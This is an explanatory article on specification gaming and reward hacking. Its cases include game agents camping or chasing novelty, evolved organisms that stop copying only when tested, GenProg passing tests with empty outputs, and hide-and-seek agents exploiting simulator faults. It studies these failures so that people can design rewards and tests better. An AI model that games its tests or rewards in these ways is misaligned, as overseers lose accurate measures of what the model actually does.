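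Dharna and colleagues call this "camping". The score also rewarded agents for descending through the dungeon, but they probably camped anyway because deeper levels are more dangerous. In an invented example, an agent that stays on an early level earns 20 points per 100 turns and survives for 5,000 turns, which gives it 1,000 points. If it descends, it earns 60 points per 100 turns and a bonus of 150, but dies after 1,000 turns with 750 points. The reward for descending is then too small to make up for the earlier death.

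An agent rewarded only for Ascension would not have ascended either, so the use of the score does not explain why these agents failed to complete the game. Rewarding the score encouraged camping, but it also let the agents learn some useful skills. It is difficult to find a reward that teaches those skills and still favours progress once the agent has them.

Rewarding a more specific achievement does not necessarily solve this. In a later NetHack experiment, an agent meant to find a character called the Oracle hallucinated one instead.

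### The agent that watched flowers

Rewards are similarly scarce in *Pokémon Red*. A player can take tens of thousands of actions, such as walking, talking to characters and fighting weak opponents, before earning a badge for beating one of the game's gym leaders. Even leaving a town, which the player must do to complete the game, may bring no immediate reward.

A programmer named Whidden wanted his agent to explore. He first rewarded it for seeing new screens, using this procedure:

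1. The program shrank each screen image and compared it with the images it had already stored.
2. If a stored image was similar enough, the agent received no reward.
3. If none was similar enough, the agent received a reward and the program stored the new image.

At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Whidden worked out the reason by examining that area.

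Unlike the boat, which could collect rewards from the same targets repeatedly, the agent could not keep collecting the reward for the same screen. But the moving parts of the picture kept combining into new screens, and watching them was easier than travelling to the next town. If the water has eight animation frames, the flowers have four, and two characters can each stand on any of 20 squares, there are 8 × 4 × 20 × 20, or 12,800, possible combinations even if the agent never moves.

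The first fix, the reward for new screens, had caused the problem. Whidden solved it by raising the novelty threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

The change worked because animations alter a fairly small part of the screen, while walking to a different place usually alters much more. A threshold between the two can separate them. If a game had large animations, or many places that looked alike, no threshold would separate them as well. A very high threshold would also make the agent treat some new places as familiar.

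Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent rewarded for surprise would stay in front of a screen showing endless random images. Dharna and colleagues point out that the problem required three conditions in the Pokémon agent's case: the agent was rewarded for novelty, the game contained random animations, and the agent observed the raw picture. An agent told only that flowers were present would not have had this problem, but it might have found another endless source of novelty in its more abstract description of the game.

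### When a proxy can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when designers can know in advance whether a reward is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward "unhackable" if switching from one policy to another can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Unhackability is a very demanding condition. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions with certain probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant proxy is useless for training because it gives every policy the same score. The result excludes pairs that rank all policies in exactly the same order, such as a reward and its potential-based version.

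An example with three policies shows why randomness matters:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 8 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture: Z 70% of the time, X 30% | 7 | 7 |

If the agent can use only X, Y or Z, the proxy is safe. Z earns more than Y, and Y more than X, under both rewards, so any switch that raises one reward also raises the other. This is no longer true if the agent can also use the mixture. Switching from the mixture to Y raises the proxy reward from 7 to 8 but lowers the true reward from 7 to 5.

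The builder could avoid the problem by limiting the agent to a finite set of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. But many learning methods gradually adjust the probabilities of different actions, and the problem arises from the freedom to make those adjustments.

A proxy is "hackable" if some change that raises the proxy reward would lower the true reward. An agent trained on a hackable proxy can still do well. In the table, an agent that fully maximises the proxy ends up with Z, which is also best by the true reward. Whether training makes a harmful change depends on the task, the agent and how long the training lasts.

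Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a weak algorithm may learn something close to the intended behaviour from a slightly faulty specification because it cannot find the loophole, while a stronger one finds it. Pan and colleagues, whose nine hand-built proxies appeared in the first section, tested this in 2022 and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. A reward that works in tests on a small agent may therefore fail with a larger one.

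### Charging the agent for the gap

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a preprint from October 2026, tests a more deliberate fix. Hilda Adwubi Osei built a world of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up a piece of dirt and carry it to the bin, or hide it under a rug. It can carry only one piece at a time.

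The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares without visible dirt. The bin's square never counts, so the reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts only the pieces of dirt the agent puts in the bin. Hiding a piece takes one action and raises the sensor's reading as much as taking it to the bin.

Osei also used potential-based shaping to lead the agent towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 practice games, the agent still gamed the sensor. It reached a reading of 23 by covering two pieces of dirt, and it put nothing in the bin. The shaping did not cause this, because the sensor already gave the agent no reason to prefer the bin to the rug.

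The repair charges the agent a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt it covers, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the game ends. These costs make it possible to account for the whole gap between the two rewards:

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

A piece of dirt that reaches the bin adds 1 to the left side and 1 to the true reward. A piece that the agent covers or never delivers adds 1 to the left side and 1 to the cost. A piece that it leaves alone adds nothing to either side.

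This gives a guarantee if the program strictly limits the cost. For example, if the program ends the game before the cost can exceed 1, and the sensor reading has risen by 3, the agent must have put at least two pieces in the bin. But an agent that does nothing also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee does not make the agent useful. Osei's experiment subtracted twice the cost from the training reward instead of testing a strict limit, so covering a piece of dirt earned 1 from the sensor but lost 2.

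The final results were:

| | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces in the bin | 0 | 2 |

The repaired agent stopped using the rug, but it probably still gamed the sensor to some extent. Osei writes that it neither hid nor abandoned any dirt, but the preprint reports a cost of 1 for this agent. With no covered dirt, that cost can only have come from a piece the agent was still carrying at the end. The unrepaired agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. A reading of 23 means that three pieces had disappeared from the sensor's view, but the preprint lists a gain of only 2 for this agent in its check of the equation.

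The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The repaired agent had 800 practice games instead of 500, and half of its training examples came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired agent. This suggests the demonstrations were at least as important as the penalty. A run with demonstrations but no penalty, and tests on more than one arrangement of the dirt, would have helped to separate the two effects.

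Osei could write an exact penalty because the small world had only two ways to fool the sensor, and both were known in advance. To write one for *CoastRunners*, someone would first have had to notice that the boat could keep scoring points by circling in the lagoon.

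## Special-purpose systems outside board and video games, 2001 to 2012

The racing boat and the cleaning agent learned from reward. Evolutionary algorithms, which select candidates by their scores on a formula called a fitness function, find the same kinds of loophole. Both methods are optimisers, which keep searching for candidates that score higher. Ordinary software doesn't search this way, but it can still behave in ways its builders didn't expect, as two booksellers, IBM and a stockbroker found in 2011 and 2012.

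### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied how computer programs that copied themselves with occasional random changes evolved to cope with frequent mutations. A program that performed certain tasks could run its code faster, and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study only how the programs withstood harmful mutations, and these gains in speed interfered with this.

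Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the preprint of Lehman's collection, describe the filter that Ofria added:

1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast the mutant copied itself.
3. It deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

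Copying rates stayed level at first, then started to rise again. Ofria eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the filter because they appeared not to reproduce in the test, but in the normal environment they copied faster than their parents.

Some mutants presumably happened to carry code that halted copying on the test inputs. The filter deleted fast mutants without this code and spared those with it, so the code spread without any organism needing to know it was in a test. The filter therefore caused the halting, which would have been useless without a test to pass, but not the rise in copying rates that it was supposed to prevent.

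Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now randomly performed the tasks that gave them speed only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

A calculation shows why that was enough. Suppose ordinary organisms double in number every generation, and a mutant that performs the task half the time copies itself 1.5 times as fast. The filter deletes half of these mutants, but it tests only new mutants, so the survivors' unmutated offspring keep the advantage. After two ordinary generations, the surviving half has as many descendants as the full group would have had without the mutation. After ten, it has 16 times as many.

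Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. The system now measured speed in the environment where the organisms lived, so they no longer benefited from behaving differently in a separate test.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a safeguard that backfired in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. To avoid runaway computations, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. The limit caused this behaviour, since sleeping had no obvious advantage without it. In another test, GenProg repaired a number-sorting program by making it return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The researchers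 eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### The oscillator that became a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output repeats at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator without any capacitors. His equipment, described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, was a board of programmable switches with ten transistors plugged into it. A computer set the switches for each candidate and measured the real circuit instead of simulating it.

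In Layzell's preliminary experiments, only the frequency and amplitude (strength) of an oscillation earned credit. Transistors connected at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate, so evolution had nothing to build on. This was the NetHack problem in another form, and Layzell solved it in a similar way, by giving credit for something easier. Any output now earned some fitness, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the formula was:

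fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The target was 25 kHz. At or below 60 Hz, the fitness equalled a.

The constant k made a perfect frequency worth 3 volts. Assuming that amplitude was also in volts, three circuits would have scored as follows:

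| Circuit | Amplitude | Frequency reading | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with no usable frequency | 0.04 | none | 0.04 |
| Weak radio signal that looks steady | 0.04 | 25 kHz | 3.04 |
| Real oscillator | 0.10 | 25 kHz | 3.10 |

The formula distinguished a steady signal from noise very well, but it barely distinguished a real oscillator from a receiver, because the signal's source did not affect the score. The computer took its 20 readings 0.1 milliseconds apart, so it sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A radio signal that happened to hold steady for that long could earn a high score.

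Layzell had allowed for one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. He chose the 60 Hz limit so that circuits could not earn frequency credit from it, but this guarded only against a source he had anticipated.

Some circuits with high fitness looked different on an oscilloscope. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell cautiously concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, which supports the idea that they were sensitive to their electrical surroundings. This effect doesn't identify the PCs as the source of the radio waves, and Bird and Layzell do not report switching them off to check.

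The credit for noise and the short sample both helped produce the radio, but no experiment separated their effects. The fix also did what Layzell wanted, as ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve and did not treat the radio as a fault to repair. They counted it as only the second device to have constructed its own sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

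Game agents have exploited errors in simulated physics, but Layzell's circuits relied on real physical effects he had not planned for. Some of his earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it gave them a path to ground. Other oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

### A $23 million book about flies

An optimiser that is still running after a builder closes one loophole may find another, as Ofria's organisms did. Ordinary code does not search for loopholes, and its faults remain as they are until some combination of circumstances, possibly including someone else's code, triggers them.

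In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

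Automatic pricing was common on Amazon. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. Profnath would have the cheapest new copy if it undercut its rival very slightly, without giving up much money. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book. It could rely on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, then buy profnath's copy and resell it, which would require a markup.

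Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays put. Together, they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. Starting from the first price Eisen saw, the two rules give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 4.49 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

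Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 the day after the discovery, which matches the second round. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which matches the tenth. Two fixed multiplications therefore explain the whole climb he watched.

The price rose because the product of the two ratios was greater than 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22 percent instead of 0.17 percent, the product would have been about 0.99, and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero. Neither seller's software was searching for a higher price, and no repair started the rise.

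On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. Lowering the price removed the absurd figure but did not change the ratios. If both sellers had kept their rules, bordeebook's price would have passed the old peak after another 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks. A maximum price would have stopped the climb earlier, though both copies could still have become far too expensive to sell.

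### Watson repeats a wrong answer

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. One clue was about the decade in which Oreo cookies were introduced. Jennings wrongly answered "20s", and Watson then answered "1920s", according to eWeek's *IBM’s Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* (2011). The Los Angeles Times' *IBM’s Watson on Jeopardy* (2011) reports that the host, Alex Trebek, told Watson that Jennings had already said that.

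Watson received the clues electronically and could not hear, so after a rival answered wrongly, it still gave the answer it had ranked highest when it first processed the clue. According to SmartData Collective, IBM considered speech recognition at the start but found that it added complications. David Gondek, one of the researchers, told IT Jungle (2011) that understanding the clues, finding answers and planning bets were hard enough without recognising three people's speech.

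Watson repeated the wrong answer because it received no input telling it what its rivals had said. The error did not come from a repair or from an optimiser finding a loophole. Leaving out speech recognition may have been reasonable, since the IT Jungle reporter believed that such a repeat happened only once in three days. A simpler option was to send Watson each rival's wrong answer as text and have it discard any matching answer. But a filter that looked only for identical text would have missed this case, because "20s" and "1920s" are different strings.

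A change to the program may explain a more famous mistake. A clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players answered Chicago. CIO Insight's *IBM’s Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reports that Watson answered Toronto, with several question marks to show its low confidence.

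In The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, a former colleague of the Watson researchers gives their explanation for the Toronto answer. The team had at first used a clue's category to filter out answers, but many *Jeopardy!* categories are jokes or puns. Watson got more answers right without the filter, so the team switched it off. With the filter on, Watson would have rejected Toronto and given its second choice, Chicago. On this account, a fix that helped Watson get more answers right overall caused the mistake. The account is second-hand, and Watson's lead researcher, David Ferrucci, cited several confusing factors at the time, so the missing filter may not have been the only cause.

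### Knight Capital's old code

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software failure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the main source for what happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send its customers' orders to stock exchanges. SMARS could split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, such as ten purchases of 100 shares to fill an order for 1,000. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete.

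Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counting step earlier in the SMARS code. They did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop when it should.

In July 2012, Knight needed to prepare SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a setting that tells a program which part of its code to run. The flag had once switched on Power Peg, so turning it on would now run the new code on an updated server but Power Peg on a server that still had the old code. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

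When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares.

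The 2005 change created the fault, and the reused flag and the missed server exposed it seven years later. If Power Peg had still counted shares, the eighth server would have stopped after filling each order, and even with the fault, the flag would have activated only the new code had the technician updated all eight servers.

Knight could have found the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. SMARS also lacked a check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have shown an enormous mismatch.

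Knight's staff made the failure worse with one attempted repair. While SMARS was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the reused flag now activated it there too. The fault was in the earlier version, so reverting to it was the wrong repair, though it is often a sensible response to a failed update. To choose the right one, the staff would have needed to know that the eighth server was different.

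Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled earlier failures. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data to generate prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, so SMARS still had no control that could stop it in August 2012.

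## Training shortcuts and simulator repairs in deep reinforcement learning, 2013 to 2024

Ofria's organisms evolved to behave one way in his test environment and another way in the world where they lived. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by reward, can produce a similar mismatch. Developers often rescale rewards, end attempts early or replace a slow game with a faster imitation, because training would otherwise be unstable or take too long. The agent then learns what earns reward under the altered conditions, which may not work in the original game.

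### Why a ghost was worth no more than a pellet

In 2015, DeepMind researchers published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment. They used the same settings for every game, although the games award very different numbers of points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that no reward in Pong is larger than 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600.

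This makes it hard to choose a step size, the setting that controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A step size that suits Pong can cause huge changes in Ms. Pac-Man and ruin what the network has already learned, while one that suits Ms. Pac-Man would hardly change anything in Pong. According to van Hasselt and colleagues' analysis, doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the changes to its lower layers.

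DQN's builders fixed this by clipping the rewards. Any reward above 1 became 1, and any reward below −1 became −1.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase her. The paper gives a pellet as 25 points and a ghost as at least 100. Both numbers are above 1, so the clipped agent received a reward of 1 for either. Suppose the agent can eat five pellets in the time it takes to catch a ghost worth 400 points:

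| Choice | Points in the game | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Eat five pellets | 125 | 5 |
| Catch one ghost | 400 | 1 |

The agent learns to eat the pellets, because clipping rewards it for scoring often, whatever the size of each score.

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the real points without losing stability. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running average μ and a running measure of spread σ for the targets, which are the values that the network is learning to predict. It then trains the network on

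normalised target = (target − μ) / σ

Changing σ during training would normally alter every prediction the network has learned. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10, and the network's output for some position is 0.5, which represents a value of 5. If a few large rewards raise σ to 100, the same output would represent 50, although nothing about that position has changed. Pop-Art therefore divides the weights in the network's last layer by 10 at the same time, which lowers the output to 0.05 and keeps the predicted value at 5.

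The researchers tested this correction on a simple task in which a network had to predict numbers up to 1,023 and, once every thousand examples, the number 65,535. Rescaling without the correction led to large errors after each appearance of 65,535, while Pop-Art performed much better.

They then trained the same learning algorithm on 57 Atari games with clipping, with Pop-Art alone, and with neither. With neither, the typical size of an update differed between games by a factor of more than a million, even excluding the most extreme 5 percent of games. The factor was nearly 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

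Without clipping, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. Its score in Ms. Pac-Man rose, but some other games went badly:

| Game | Random actions | Human tester | With clipping | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
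| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

This comparison is good evidence that clipping caused the agent to ignore ghosts, since the agent hunted them once it received the real points. It is weaker evidence that clipping was a mistake, because Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games but worse on the other 25, and the median difference was only 0.4 percent.

In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, which learned from the real points, scored less in the long run than the agent trained on clipped rewards. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, a reward 12 seconds away counts for only about 16 percent of its value, so neither agent could give much weight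 to the dangers of the next level.

Clipping also suited the design of many Atari games, where collecting many rewards regardless of their size tends to work well, according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021). It was meant to stabilise training, but it also steered agents towards this useful strategy, and they lost that guidance when researchers removed clipping.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes one agent that learned all 57 Atari games. Pop-Art made reward clipping unnecessary for stable training, although the agent's median score was still slightly higher with clipping (110 percent of the human level) than without it (101 percent). A comparable agent without Pop-Art barely reached 60 percent with clipping and stayed close to zero without it.

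According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), builders who wanted to use unclipped rewards in Atari mostly used target compression. This method shrinks large values much more than small ones. Taking square roots, for example, would turn 25 into 5 and 1,600 into 40, so a ghost would still be worth more than a pellet.

Pop-Art copes better with some changes of reward scale than with others. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test on a small game called Catch. When the experimenters multiplied every reward by 1,000, an ordinary agent scored 0.002 and a Pop-Art agent 0.996. When they divided every reward by 1,000, both agents scored close to zero.

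### Games that an agent could memorise

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment originally reproduced this. Every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, without reacting to the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that deliberately memorises sequences of actions. It stores the sequences it has tried in a tree and repeats the best one, occasionally adding a random action to look for something better. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to establish exactly what a sequence earns. In an earlier comparison, which used a different evaluation method, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

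Researchers had already tried to prevent algorithms from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. DQN's builders began each test game with a random number of "no-ops", steps on which the player does nothing. With a limit of 30 no-ops, there are at most 31 starting points, and the game is still deterministic after each of them, so an algorithm like the Brute can memorise a sequence for each start. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect.

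Occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also hurt a good player's performance. In Q\*bert, one wrong action may make the character fall off the pyramid and lose a life.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. On each time step, there is a fixed chance that the game repeats the previous action and ignores the new one. They set this chance at 25 percent:

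- with probability 0.75, the game carries out the new action
- with probability 0.25, it carries out the previous action again

A new action therefore has a 75 percent chance of starting immediately, a 19 percent chance of starting one step late and a 5 percent chance of starting two steps late. At 60 steps a second, an agent that watches the screen can easily allow for such delays. But a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has only about a 0.3 percent chance of making them all on time.

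Sticky actions also let the agent cancel an action that the game is still repeating. In Q\*bert, the agent can switch to a no-op before the character reaches the edge and will usually stop in time.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
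| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the original version of Space Invaders, the Brute appeared to be more than twice as good as DQN. With sticky actions, DQN scored more than four times as much as the Brute. DQN's own scores hardly changed, which suggests that it had not been relying on memorised sequences, at least in these games.

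The researchers also tested an agent that used hand-designed features of the screen. They concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, but this agent lost nearly a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders. Some of that loss may have occurred because delayed controls make the games harder to play, so a lower score with sticky actions doesn't prove that an agent had memorised the game.

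The no-ops failed to prevent memorisation, which the original console had made possible. Its designers had no reason to worry about a player who could repeat thousands of button presses with perfect timing.

### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

*StarCraft II* led to a dispute about how quickly a program should be allowed to act. Players give orders to many units in real time, so a player who can issue useful orders faster has a large advantage. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM).

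DeepMind announced its program for the full game of StarCraft II in *AlphaStar* (2019). In December 2018, AlphaStar had won five games against the professional player TLO and five against MaNa, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. TLO played Protoss, which was not his usual race, while MaNa specialised in it. DeepMind kept the results secret until January 2019.

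DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's actions so that it could not win merely by being faster than a person. But the limits applied to totals over windows of time, which left room for short bursts. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 300 actions in any minute:

| Player | Actions in 50 quiet seconds | Actions in a 10-second fight | Total | Speed during the fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 210 | 90 | 300 | 540 APM |
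| Program | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,200 APM |

Both players stay within the limit, but the program is more than twice as fast when speed matters most. A limit over a shorter window would reduce the difference. If the program were limited to 90 actions in any ten seconds, it could not be faster than the person over the whole fight, though it might still be faster for a second or two.

Players objected to bursts of this kind. One participant in the forum thread *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* (2019) said that AlphaStar had reached 1,500 actions a minute, which no human could do. In another thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a player complained about its "inhuman" control of stalkers, a type of Protoss soldier. AlphaStar had controlled them in three places at once and beaten an army of immortals, a stronger unit.

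The same thread raised a problem with APM as a measure. Some of a human player's clicks have no effect, so players also count effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves those clicks out. A program that wastes no clicks can have the same APM as a person while giving many more useful orders.

In *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young relays Aleksi Pietikäinen's argument that AlphaStar could act at least twice as fast during a fight as Serral, whom Pietikäinen considered the fastest player in the world. Pietikäinen thought their average effective actions per minute might still be similar.

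A former semi-professional player disagreed with these objections in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, calling the whole debate about APM misguided. He argued that skill at *StarCraft* is largely the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so a program that does this faster is better at the game. One forum member also found it odd that people admired a Korean professional's superior control of his soldiers but dismissed similar play by AlphaStar.

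These replies are reasonable if the question is whether AlphaStar was good at *StarCraft*, but they don't address whether it had outsmarted its opponents, which is what some players wanted to know. A tactic that works only with superhuman control is little evidence of strategic skill, because a human player who thought of it could not have carried it out.

For its next test, DeepMind (2019) reported in October, AlphaStar saw the game through a movable camera view, as people do, and had stronger limits on its actions. DeepMind called these conditions "professionally approved". It argued that the game's designers had assumed human limits on reaction time and speed, so removing those limits would change the nature of the game. It also reported that AlphaStar's peak action rates were now substantially lower than those of human players, which addressed the complaint about bursts.

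The new version played online against human opponents and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* ranks it above 99.8 percent of officially ranked players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it was in the top 0.15 percent of the 90,000 players on the European servers, which is roughly the top 135.

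AlphaStar could therefore beat very good players without the disputed bursts. But this result doesn't show how much the bursts had contributed to the December wins, because DeepMind had changed the camera, the training and the opponents as well as the limits.

AlphaStar could have acted even faster with no limits on its actions, so the first limits did not cause its speed. They may have led it to save its actions for fights, but DeepMind doesn't appear to have tested this by training otherwise identical agents under different limits.

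### Hide-and-seek and the edge of the world

Unlike AlphaStar, which stayed within the rules its builders had set, the agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment repeatedly exploited things the builders had left out. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes the experiment. Teams of hiders and seekers trained against each other in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but neither team earned any for using the objects.

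In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the ground had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to pick up a wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards forever. Hiders always get a head start, so seekers running at the same speed never catch up, and the hiders won every time.

The researchers enclosed the playground with walls and added a penalty for agents that went too far outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents found a way through the walls. The repair worked, and the teams began to compete in the way the researchers had hoped:

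1. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to block the entrances to a room with boxes and lock them in place.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to move a ramp against an obstacle and climb over it.

Getting rid of the ramps then benefited the hiders. They learned to push a ramp into a corner of the playground at a precise angle, which made the simulator let it pass through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

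The seekers found a different fault: the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move and take the box with it. The seekers moved a box next to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues called this "box surfing".

The repair contributed to these exploits in different ways. One exploit, pushing a ramp out of the playground, depended on an outer wall that the ramp could pass through, so the repair exposed a fault in how the simulator handled contact between objects. The new penalty could not prevent this exploit because it applied to agents that left the playground, not to ramps.

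Box surfing was possible because a rule let agents push themselves while off the ground, and it would have been possible on the endless plane too. But as long as the hiders could escape by running away, neither team had much to gain from a ramp or a box. The outer walls removed this easiest way to win, which made it worthwhile for the agents to discover other faults that the repair had left in place.

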